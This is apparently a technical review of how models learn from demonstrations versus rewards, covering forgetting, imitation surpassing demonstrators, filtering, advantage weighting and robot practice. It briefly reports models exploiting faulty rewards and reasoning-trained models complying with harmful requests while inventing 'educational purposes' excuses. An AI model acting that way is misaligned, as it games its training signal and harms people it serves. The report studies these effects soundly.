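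Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat fine-tuning for legal translation. Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on five reasoning tests when both methods used the same questions and number of updates. However, the amount of computing differed, and the fine-tuned model had a larger model's solutions to copy. Much of the apparent difference between the training methods depends on whose answers the model copies and how much the prompts vary.

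Short training runs can also make imitation look worse than it is. After one pass through the examples, Ren and colleagues' model had improved at mathematics but had gained little or got worse on some other tests. After eight passes, it beat the base model on most of those tests too. With the same number of updates, a model trained for eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 61.7% on AIME, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000.

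### Forgetting, and the choice among correct answers

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages older abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a small language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested them on unrelated skills. Among versions that performed equally well on the new task, the fine-tuned ones had lost much more of these skills than those trained by reinforcement learning, which had lost very little.

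The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the average is over prompts $x$ from the new task. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a smaller experiment, regardless of training method. Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more common. A human answer may be equally good but very unlike what the model would write.

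The smaller experiment separates the training method from the choice of answers. A network had to answer with any even digit when shown an even digit and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so every picture had five correct answers. Fine-tuning on an arbitrary choice of correct answers caused a lot of forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct answers closest to those the original network would have given, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

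*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a way to train on demonstrations in which one copy of the model sees the demonstration and uses it to guide the attempts of another copy that doesn't. The second copy learns the skill largely in its own words and forgets less.

In a theory published in October 2025, Joshi and colleagues showed that having many correct answers to a question also affects how many examples a model needs. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten correct answers each, and a writer picks with equal probability from some or all of the correct answers to each question. There are $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ possible selections for one question, so there are $1{,}023^{1000}$ possible writers who give only correct answers. Likelihood training searches among these writers for the one who produced the examples, although any of them would get full marks.

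The method that Joshi and colleagues propose instead assumes only that the true answer key belongs to a known set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate scoring rules. If the writers always answer correctly, its error rate after $m$ examples is at most about

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{R}|}{m}$$

If the candidates are all the scoring networks with $N$ weights of 32 bits each, $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most about $32N$, however many correct answers each question has. Likelihood training can still work well if the writers' habits are simple. A developer can help by giving the writers a style guide that settles wording and layout, so that the model has fewer arbitrary choices to copy.

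### What laboratories use demonstrations for

A reinforcement learner needs some successes to learn from, and demonstrations can provide them. Lin and colleagues' models rarely earned any reward until ten steps of fine-tuning had shown them how to attempt the puzzles. Chu and colleagues had to use fine-tuning first to get answers in a stable format. R1-Zero did not need this help because its base model already solved some of the problems.

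DeepSeek gave R1 examples mainly to make it pleasant to use, with reasoning in the first person and in the language of the question. It also used human-annotated examples for tasks with no reliable reward, and limited reinforcement learning on those tasks to hundreds of steps because a model can learn to exploit a faulty reward. Even so, R1's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how much judges like a model's answers, rose most in the last stage, from 62.1% to 87.6%. That stage included rewards based on preferences.

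*DeepSeek-R1* is evidence about only one laboratory and one model, released in January 2025. That model couldn't use search engines or calculators, so its training isn't evidence of how developers teach a model to operate a computer. WebGPT showed that recordings of people could teach a model to use a simple browser, but that was in 2021. This report leaves open how heavily the leading laboratories rely, in late 2026, on recorded computer use or on answers from doctors, lawyers and other experts. R1's success without human reasoning examples is no reason to assume that they have stopped buying such demonstrations.

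### Deciding whether to write more

Demonstrations work best for behaviour the model can already produce, such as a tone of voice, a layout, a set of commands or a habit of checking its work. They are a poor way to add facts, since training on answers beyond a model's knowledge can teach it to invent facts. The model also has to be capable enough to use the examples. A set of 20,000 reasoning examples helped Qwen3-14B on a wide range of tests but gave little or no benefit to a version with 1.7 billion weights, which copied the length of the reasoning without becoming much better at reasoning.

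Suppose a clinic has 2,000 doctors' replies to patients and is deciding whether to pay for 2,000 more. It could train models on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 replies, with the same number of passes through each set, and ask doctors to compare the results without knowing which model wrote which. If the last doubling won only 53% of comparisons, as in WebGPT, the next doubling would probably help no more than that. The clinic would need about 1,000 comparisons to distinguish 53% from an even split. The doctors should also compare the model's replies with their colleagues'. If the model already wins half of these comparisons, more replies from the same doctors would improve it little.

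Before paying for more replies, the clinic should check that it has made full use of the ones it has. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, responses became very long early in training, when performance was often at its worst, and shortened as performance recovered. Unusually long answers can mean the model needs more passes over the existing replies rather than new examples. If answers start to lengthen again late in training while scores fall, training has probably gone on too long or used too high a learning rate.

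Training and validation losses are poor guides to how well a model will perform. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 16 passes over the data. Validation loss began to rise after the first pass, but people's ratings kept improving with further passes. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that training on reasoning from a version of R1 gave a much lower training loss than training on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but produced a model that did worse on reasoning tests. Removing examples that kept branching off in new directions improved the results, so deleting some demonstrations may help more than adding others.

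Another useful test is to change the instructions. If the clinic asks for two-sentence replies and the model still writes its usual four paragraphs, the clinic needs training examples with different instructions, because more replies to the same prompt will only strengthen the pattern.

The clinic should also test abilities that the demonstrations never mention. Ren and colleagues' models became more likely to comply with harmful requests after training only on mathematical reasoning. In 67% of responses to such requests, the model produced an excuse for complying, such as that the information was for educational purposes, compared with 6% before training. After training on the same solutions without the reasoning, the figure was 31%. A clinic that checked only the quality of its model's medical replies would miss a change like this, and training on more of the same replies could make it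 worse.

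## When a copy outperforms the people it copied

A policy trained only by imitation, without any reward, can outperform everyone it learned from. People make mistakes inconsistently, and different people make different mistakes, so a copy that always takes the most common action in each situation avoids many of them.

Zhang and colleagues call this effect transcendence, the title of their paper. Suppose $k$ demonstrators have policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k$, and $J(\pi)$ is a policy's average reward over a set of test questions. The copy $\hat\pi$ transcends its demonstrators if

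$$J(\hat\pi) > \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

The copy therefore has to beat the best demonstrator, not just the average one.

### Why a faithful copy can't beat the best of a group

As mentioned earlier, a faithful copy of several demonstrators gets the average of their scores if they all answer the same questions and contribute equally to the data. In symbols, the copy's policy is $\hat\pi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i$, so

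$$J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \le \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

If three couriers are on time in 90%, 60% and 60% of trips, a model that copies them equally is on time in 70%. It beats two of them but not the best. To do better on the same trips, it has to depart from the probabilities it learned.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

Lowering the sampling temperature $\tau$ is a simple way to depart from them. In its usual form, it raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

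$$\pi_\tau(a \mid o) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid o)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the most common action. The table applies this to copies of two couriers. As before, parcels arrive on time on 90% of trips by route A and 20% of trips by route B. One courier takes A 70% of the time, and the other usually takes the worse route, choosing A only 40% of the time.

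| Temperature | Copy of the 70% courier takes A | Success rate | Copy of the 40% courier takes A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.69 | 40% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.79 | 31% | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 0.88 | 16% | 0.32 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.20 |

A low temperature strengthens the courier's preference, whether it is good or bad.

With several demonstrators, a copy at near-zero temperature takes the action most common among them, much as in a vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that the copy beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the most common action would beat that demonstrator.

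The most common action across all demonstrators can be right even if each demonstrator is usually wrong. Suppose two people choose between left, middle and right, and only the middle is correct. Each picks it 45% of the time, but one person's errors all go left and the other's all go right. On average, they pick the middle 45% of the time and each side 27.5% of the time, so a copy that takes the most common action always picks the middle.

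A copy can outperform even a single demonstrator if the demonstrator's errors are random. Suppose someone guesses among ten options 80% of the time and picks the right one the rest of the time. They choose the right option in 28% of cases and each wrong option in only 8%, so a copy that takes the most common option is always right. The numbers are the same for the pooled answers of five specialists who each know one field perfectly and guess in the other four.

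Real non-specialists rarely guess at random, and voting can't remove a mistake that most of them share. Voting can also override a minority that is right. In the earlier example, always prescribing the more common drug meant giving penicillin to every allergic patient.

### Voting on steps and voting on episodes

A low temperature usually favors the most common action at each step separately, and a sequence of those actions isn't always the most common episode. Cowling's robot arm could freeze for this reason, even though the operator always moved eventually.

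Text has the same problem. Suppose 60% of writers begin a solution with algebra and 40% with a diagram. The algebra writers then split evenly among three methods, while the diagram writers all use a single method. Taking the most common option at each step produces a solution that only 20% of writers gave, although 40% gave the diagram solution.

A model could instead sharpen its probabilities for whole answers by sampling in proportion to $\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ above 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that adjusting each token separately can't match this distribution without information about the whole sequence. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) approximates the distribution by using more computation when the model answers. Without further training or a reward, the method did about as well on reasoning as a model trained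 by reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

The exact distribution that power sampling targets may not matter much. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match it far more closely than the sampling methods do, but the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps by finding answers to which the original model already assigns high probability. That supports the idea that common answers tend to be good ones. It doesn't show that a model has surpassed the people who wrote its training text, because the paper compared it with another model.

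### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested transcendence with about a billion games that people had played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They made three training sets, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a network with 50 million weights on each. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. A network lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

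The researchers rated each network by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper also gives a figure of about 1450 for the 1000 network. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent scores about 93% against them. These two networks surpassed their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass its data at any temperature.

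The researchers then looked for the source of the gain in 100 games that the 1000 network played against Stockfish's lowest level. For each move, they used Stockfish to estimate the network's chance of winning and compared it with the average for 100 alternative moves sampled at temperature 1.

| Measure | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of winning | 37.8% | 40.0% |
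| Chose Stockfish's best move | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| Chose one of Stockfish's five best moves | 56.3% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per move, but the gain was much larger in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues think weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at an important moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually not a blunder.

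Few games are still alike after about 15 moves, so in most positions this can't be a literal vote, and the network has to group similar positions. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of this grouping in the network's internal activity, where positions with a clear winner were separate from openings.

They think the 1500 network failed because of a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the players' moves varied less in the sets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way.

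The evidence for this explanation is limited. It comes from three training sets, and the measure of diversity leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three networks may also have been close to the limit of what a small network can do without the board as input.

An earlier project gives some reason to suspect such a limit. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained on players at a different level from 1100 to 1900. They report that every version, including those trained on players rated 1500 or more, plays above the level of its training games. They compare playing the 1100 version to facing a "committee" of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The two projects differ in other ways, so training larger networks on Zhang and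 colleagues' 1500 set would be a better test.

Maia also keeps the mistakes that players share. When a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In one position, its networks predict that players rated below about 1500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a vote among those players would choose it too.

Zhang and colleagues don't present their result as evidence of new ideas. They say that removing errors gives no reason to think a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

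### Combining what different people know

Copies can also benefit from demonstrators who know different things. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a copy can outperform the people it copied: removing errors by voting, selecting the right expert for each question, and combining knowledge that no single expert has.

Selection can work even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a faithful copy also scores 60%. But if each supplies 80% of the answers in their own field, the copy scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$. The result about averages still holds, but it assumes that everyone contributes equally to every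 question.

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues proved that a faithful copy can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\right] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the share of training answers to $x$ that $a$ wrote. On average, the better expert on a question has to write more of its answers. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the copy outperforms every expert. If one expert is better on every question and also writes more of the answers to each, the condition holds, but the copy is still worse than that expert.

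To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They trained a language model on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world.

In the voting experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs in place of the rest. After training on 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1. The number of experts matters because each expert keeps repeating its own false beliefs. With 100 experts, about 20 know a given fact, while the others give many different wrong answers. With only five, the right answer may be no more common than a wrong one.

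In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. The researchers varied how often experts included a fact from an area they knew nothing about, from never to 20% of the time. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own areas, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect.

Combining different experts' knowledge was harder. For example, to name the award a film's screenwriter received, the model might need one expert's knowledge of who wrote the film and another's knowledge of the award. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, and its training included 80,000 two-step examples that a single expert could answer. On questions that needed two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut that guesses a common answer of the right type. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the score to 37%.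 Letting the model name the screenwriter before the award raised it to over 60%, because some expert could then answer each step.

Abreu and colleagues suggest that a model will learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising every two-step answer. With 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 facts to store, combining should already have been simpler, unless it adds a lot of complexity itself. The score of 34% suggests that real training doesn't favour the simpler method very strongly. The experiments also don't test whether a model can discover facts that none of the experts knew.

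### Consistency, speed and fatigue

A copy can do better than its demonstrator without having better judgement. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test scores to decide whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted an equation that predicted their ratings from a weighted sum of 11 test scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

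For 86% of the psychologists, the equation's ratings agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist's own ratings did. This was still true for 79% of them when Goldberg fitted the equations to a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest. The typical correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for an equation and 0.28 for a psychologist.

Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired, ill and distracted, so they don't always judge the same case in the same way. The equation applies the psychologist's usual weights every time. His analysis splits a psychologist's accuracy into two parts:

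$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = r_{\text{equation}} \times R_s + \text{accuracy the equation misses}$$

$R_s$ measures how well the equation predicts the psychologist's ratings, and was typically 0.77. Departures from the equation would therefore have lowered accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.24, but some of them reflected real insight, which raised the psychologist's accuracy to 0.28. An equation outperforms the person it copies when that person's inconsistency lowers accuracy more than their insight raises it.

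The gain was small compared with the differences between people. The best psychologist reached 0.39, well above the typical equation. Averaging the ratings of all 29 gave 0.35. Fitting an equation to that average did not improve on this, giving 0.33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

Later studies mostly support this. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that equations of this kind beat the people they modelled in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07 in correlation. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. However, experts gained slightly more than novices in a second analysis, which corrected for measurement error and used fewer tasks, so it isn't clear which group benefits more.

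Early experiments with machine control found a similar "clean-up effect". *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes autopilots learned from people flying a simulator. Each autopilot copied one pilot and consisted of a tree of simple rules. Pruning the tree apparently removed many of the pilot's inconsistent actions and corrections after lapses of attention, and the autopilot flew very smoothly. But such copies could fail completely in situations outside their training data. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reports that in every kind of control task studied, including cranes and pole balancing, copies occasionally outperformed the people they copied, but the method didn't reliably produce a successful copy.

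A copy can also benefit from reacting faster than a person can. Bratko describes a student who learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A controller trained on recordings of the student performed well, but it changed direction about five times as often as the student did. That speed may explain some of its success.

Giving the demonstrator the same cases several times, without a time limit, helps show whether the copy has better judgement or is only more consistent or faster. If the person's most common answers are as good as the copy's, the copy's judgement is no better. A vote among different people can improve on one person's most common answers, because it can correct an error that one person makes every time.

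### Checking a claim that a model beats its demonstrators

Anyone who claims that a model surpassed people should state whether it beat the best demonstrator or only the average one. Goldberg's typical equation beat the typical psychologist but would have lost to the best one. The person and the model should also face the same cases with the same information, controls and time.

Anyone making the claim should then state whether training used any information about outcomes, since a model that learns from rewards isn't relying on imitation alone. Discarding failed demonstrations also counts as using outcomes. Finally, they should state whether the model searched when it answered, for example by drawing many answers and choosing one. The table applies these checks to three results, including one from WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model.

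| Check | Chess network trained on players up to 1000 | Equation for a typical psychologist | Best WebGPT system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it beat | The highest-rated players in its data | Its own psychologist, but not the best of the 29 | The demonstrators, in 56% of comparisons |
| Same conditions | No, its rating came from games against Stockfish | Yes, the same test scores | Nearly, but people could remember earlier pages |
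| Outcomes in training | Game results, written after the moves | None | People's preferences between answers |
| Search when answering | None | None | Chose the best of 64 answers |

The chess result is the strongest evidence here that imitation alone can surpass the best demonstrator. The network's training text included game results, but they came after the moves, so it couldn't use them to choose a move. Learning to predict the result may still have helped it recognise good positions.

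Retesting the model at a temperature of 1 helps identify why it outperformed the people it copied. If the advantage disappears, as it did for the chess networks, it probably came from favouring common actions. If it remains, the likelier causes are experts who kept to their own subjects, information about outcomes, or test conditions that favoured the model.

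## Adding information about outcomes to go past the demonstrator

A machine that copies a courier can always take the courier's most common route. This helps if the courier usually chooses well, but ruins the machine's performance if the courier usually chooses badly. If someone also records which parcels arrived on time, the machine can improve in either case.

### Keeping only the successful episodes

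The easiest way to use outcomes is to delete the failures before training. The courier who takes route A 70% of the time delivers on time by route A in 63% of all trips ($0.7 \times 0.9$) and by route B in 6% ($0.3 \times 0.2$). Once the late deliveries are gone, route A accounts for 63 of every 69 trips, or 91%. A faithful copy of the remaining trips succeeds 84% of the time instead of 69%. For the courier who takes route A only 40% of the time, deleting the failures raises route A's share to 75% and the copy's success rate from 48% to about 73%.

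Suppose action $a$ succeeds with probability $p_a$ and the demonstrator chooses it with probability $\pi^\star(a)$. Copying only the successes then gives

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a) = \frac{\pi^\star(a)\,p_a}{\sum_b \pi^\star(b)\,p_b}, \qquad J_{\text{filtered}} = J(\pi^\star) + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{J(\pi^\star)}$$

$\text{Var}(p)$ is the variance in the success probability of the demonstrator's choices. It can't be negative, so filtering never hurts in a task with one decision and unlimited data. Filtering adds nothing if all the demonstrator's choices are equally likely to succeed.

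A developer can improve the filtered copy further by sending it out, keeping its on-time deliveries and training on them. Each round multiplies the odds of route A against route B by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$.

| What the copy does | Success rate, 70% courier | Success rate, 40% courier |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every trip | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Always takes the courier's more common route | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Copies only on-time trips | 0.84 | 0.73 |
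| Copies its own on-time trips after one round of filtering | 0.89 | 0.85 |

*Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats filtering as giving each recorded action a weight of 1 if its episode's return reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. It calls the method 10% behaviour cloning when the threshold keeps the best tenth of the episodes.

In a long episode this weight is crude. If an operator fumbles two grasps and then delivers the ball, the episode counts as a success and the filter keeps both fumbles. If another operator does everything well until the ball slips at the basket, the filter deletes the whole episode. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) makes the same point about navigation, where a failed trip may contain stretches of a good route. It compares filtering with offline reinforcement learning, which also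 learns from fixed recordings but estimates the value of individual actions. Under its assumptions, the shortfall from the best policy grows in proportion to the horizon $H$ with filtering, but can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{H}$ with offline reinforcement learning.

Filtering also removes difficult cases. If an operator mostly fails when the ball is near the edge of the table, few of the remaining demonstrations will show a ball there, where the copy most needs examples.

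### Weighting each action by its advantage

A finer method scores each action instead of each episode. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the average expected return in that situation:

$$A(o, a) = Q(o, a) - V(o)$$

For the 70% courier, $V$ is 0.69, so route A has an advantage of $0.90 - 0.69 = 0.21$ and route B has $0.20 - 0.69 = -0.49$. Multiplying each action's log loss by $e^{A/\beta}$ moves the minimum from the demonstrator's policy to

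$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi^\star(a \mid o)\,e^{A(o,a)/\beta}$$

As Amin and colleagues note, a policy of this form also maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy that produced the data. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more closely the learner follows the advantage estimates and the further it can move from the demonstrator. With $\beta = 0.2$, the copy of the 70% courier takes route A 98.7% of the time and succeeds 89% of the time. The copy of the 40% courier succeeds 87% of the time.

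Advantage weighting does better than one round of filtering here because it uses the average result of each route. Filtering keeps a lucky trip along route B, but weighting by exact advantages gives that trip the same low weight as every other trip along B.

The advantage is hard to estimate when the outcome arrives long after the action. Physical Intelligence's *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and later struggles to insert it because of that grasp. The usual solution is to train a value network to predict the eventual return from the current situation. If the predicted return drops when the robot grasps the holder, the grasp gets a negative advantage, even though the failure comes later.

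*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) uses an early version of this idea, in which the learner copies the demonstrator's action only where a value network assigns it a higher value than the learner's own action.

None of these weights can add an action that nobody tried. The courier never takes route C, which is always on time, so its probability in the demonstrations is zero and stays zero whatever weight multiplies it.

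### Inferring a reward from constrained demonstrations

Sometimes the demonstrator's goal is clear but the controls prevent a good demonstration. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that people steer with a joystick, one axis at a time. The arm can move along all its axes at once, so a policy that clones the demonstrations is needlessly slow.

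Their method uses the demonstrations to measure progress and lets the robot find its own actions through reinforcement learning. A situation at step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps gets the value $\delta^{T-t}$, where $\delta$ is below 1, so the value rises to 1 at the goal. The robot's reward for each step is the increase in this value. Later rewards count for less, so a shorter path to the goal earns more.

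This works only if the robot can estimate the value of situations the demonstrator never reached. An earlier method pushed the value of everything outside the demonstrations towards zero, which discouraged the robot from leaving the demonstrated path. Li and colleagues instead look for stretches of the robot's own attempts that begin and end in situations with reliable values, and fill in the values between them. They run the value network several times with random parts switched off, and treat a value as reliable if the estimates vary no more than they do for demonstrated situations.

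Suppose the demonstrator crosses a grid in 16 steps, going along the top row and down the right-hand column, and the robot can also move diagonally. With $\delta = 0.9$, the starting corner has a value of $0.9^{16} \approx 0.19$ and the goal has a value of 1. If the robot happens to take the eight-step diagonal, the method spreads the 16 steps of progress evenly along it. The middle of the diagonal gets a value of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, which encourages the robot to go that way again. The earlier method would have pushed that value towards zero. In a similar grid task, Li and colleagues found that only their method discovered the shortcut.

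In a simulated maze where the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the method reached the goal every time, while behaviour cloning reached it 12% of the time. On a real robot arm, after training in simulation, the method completed a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, while the cloned policy took 100 seconds.

The method assumes that the demonstrator wanted to reach the final situation and that the route there didn't matter. That is reasonable when the demonstrator uses a joystick that moves one axis at a time. But if an operator carries a full cup slowly around a laptop, the recordings show a slow detour, and a robot with this reward would look for a fast path straight over the laptop. Li and colleagues mention that people sometimes restrict a robot's speed during demonstrations for safety. A learner can't tell from progress alone which restrictions came from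 the controls and which the operator would want to keep. The method also needs a clear end point, and tasks like stirring a pot or talking to a worried patient don't have one.

A learner can also go beyond the demonstrations by seeking novelty. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined a reward for resembling the demonstrator with bonuses for unfamiliar situations and for outcomes that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. Their learners outperformed the demonstrators on Atari games and simulated robots without seeing the true reward. But novelty is only loosely related to what the demonstrator wanted, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such bonuses may lead a learner to pursue an objective the demonstrations don't imply. Reaching new screens is a good way to score points in many video games, but most of the novel things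 a robot could do with a cup in a kitchen are bad.

### Practising with a reward

If people can score the robot's attempts, the robot can generate new data by practising. Amin and colleagues trained $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ this way to make espresso, assemble cardboard boxes and fold laundry, using a method they call RECAP. The robot loses 1 point at each step, and receives a large additional penalty if the episode ends in failure. The return from any point in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps left, so the robot does better by finishing sooner.

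RECAP works as follows:

1. Train a value network on demonstrations of many tasks to predict the return still to come.
2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action chunk from the rewards collected and the change in predicted value. Label the chunk "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise.
3. Train the policy to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.
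4. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every label set to "positive".
5. Run the robot with the label set to "positive" and have people mark each episode as a success or failure. An operator may also take over to correct mistakes, as in HG-DAgger, and these corrections always get a positive label.
6. Retrain the value network and the policy on all the data for that task, starting from the versions trained on many tasks, and repeat from step 5.

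The label lets the policy train on failures without imitating them when it runs. By Bayes' rule, the policy with a positive label is

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\,P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)$$

This works like filtering, except that the network also learns from the actions a filter would discard. When Amin and colleagues trained on the same T-shirt and shorts data with advantage weights instead of labels, the robot reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly than it did with labels.

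Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and the most varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping.

The robots also improved in two tests without human corrections. In the first, four robots folding T-shirts collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and output had risen by 50% after the second. In the other test, the researchers laid shirts out in a way that often made the robot fold them incorrectly, and required the collar to end up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

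Progress was less steady on boxes, where each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions. Output fell after the first round and then doubled in the second. A developer who stopped after one round might have concluded that practice made the robot worse.

These comparisons show that practice improved on a cloned policy. To show that the robot had surpassed its operators, Amin and colleagues would have to time the operators on the same shirts and boxes. Physical Intelligence cautiously writes that experience may "perhaps" let robots eventually reach superhuman performance.

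### Learning from the robot's own failures

Two methods from 2026 make more use of failed attempts. In *Beyond Imitation*, Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) leave the cloned policy unchanged and train only a separate network that estimates the value of an action chunk. This network can safely learn from failures because it predicts results instead of imitating actions. When the robot acts, the cloned policy proposes 32 or 64 chunks, the value network scores them, and the robot carries out an average weighted toward the higher-scoring chunks.

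They started with 100 demonstrations of each of two tasks for a real two-armed robot, then ran five rounds of 20 attempts. The table compares this with adding the robot's successes to the demonstrations and cloning again.

| Task | Cloned policy | Cloning the successes too | Value network, before practice | Value network, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 40% | 55% | 65% | 90% |
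| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 30% | 40% | 80% |

With so few attempts per round, a difference of 10 or 15 points could be chance, but the 50-point gap on the wallet task is too large for that.

Averaging the proposals looks risky, because an average of "left" and "right" can lead into the tree. The weighted average is also close to a plain one, because the value network's scores lie between 0 and 1 and, with the paper's settings, the best chunk gets at most $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the worst. The method may work because the proposals rarely disagree as much as "left" and "right" do. Pan and colleagues found that the actions drawn from a similar policy formed a single cluster. Running the robot with equal weights would show how much of the early gain comes from the scores rather than from averaging out random variation.

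The method can select only from what the cloned policy proposes. Giridhar and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot solve tasks on which the policy never produces a successful chunk.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, address this limit by constructing actions that the policy might not propose by itself. For a situation in a failed attempt, their program looks for a similar situation in a successful one and generates candidate actions by blending what the policy would do in each. One network predicts where each candidate would lead, and a value network scores the predicted results. The best candidate becomes a new training example. Both networks learned first from about a million video samples of people handling objects, and then from the robot's own attempts.

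Two rounds of 20 attempts, starting from 25 demonstrations per task, raised average success on five tasks from 41% to 85%. Across seven tasks and two kinds of robot, the average rose from 40% to 81%. Each task's success rate comes from only 15 trials, but the method improved on the cloned policy in every task.

On the same five tasks, advantage weighting reached 60% and a version of RECAP without human corrections reached 61%. Chen and colleagues explain that both methods can mark an action as bad but can't supply a better one. Amin and colleagues used RECAP with operators' corrections, which do supply better actions, so this result doesn't test their version.

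Chen and colleagues also tested the constructed actions directly. They returned the robot to 30 situations from failed attempts and had it carry out one correction before the original policy took over again. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-scoring candidate, 10 times with the middle one and once with the lowest. The scores therefore help predict which corrections will work, although the highest-scoring candidate still failed in more than a third of cases.

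### Go with and without human games

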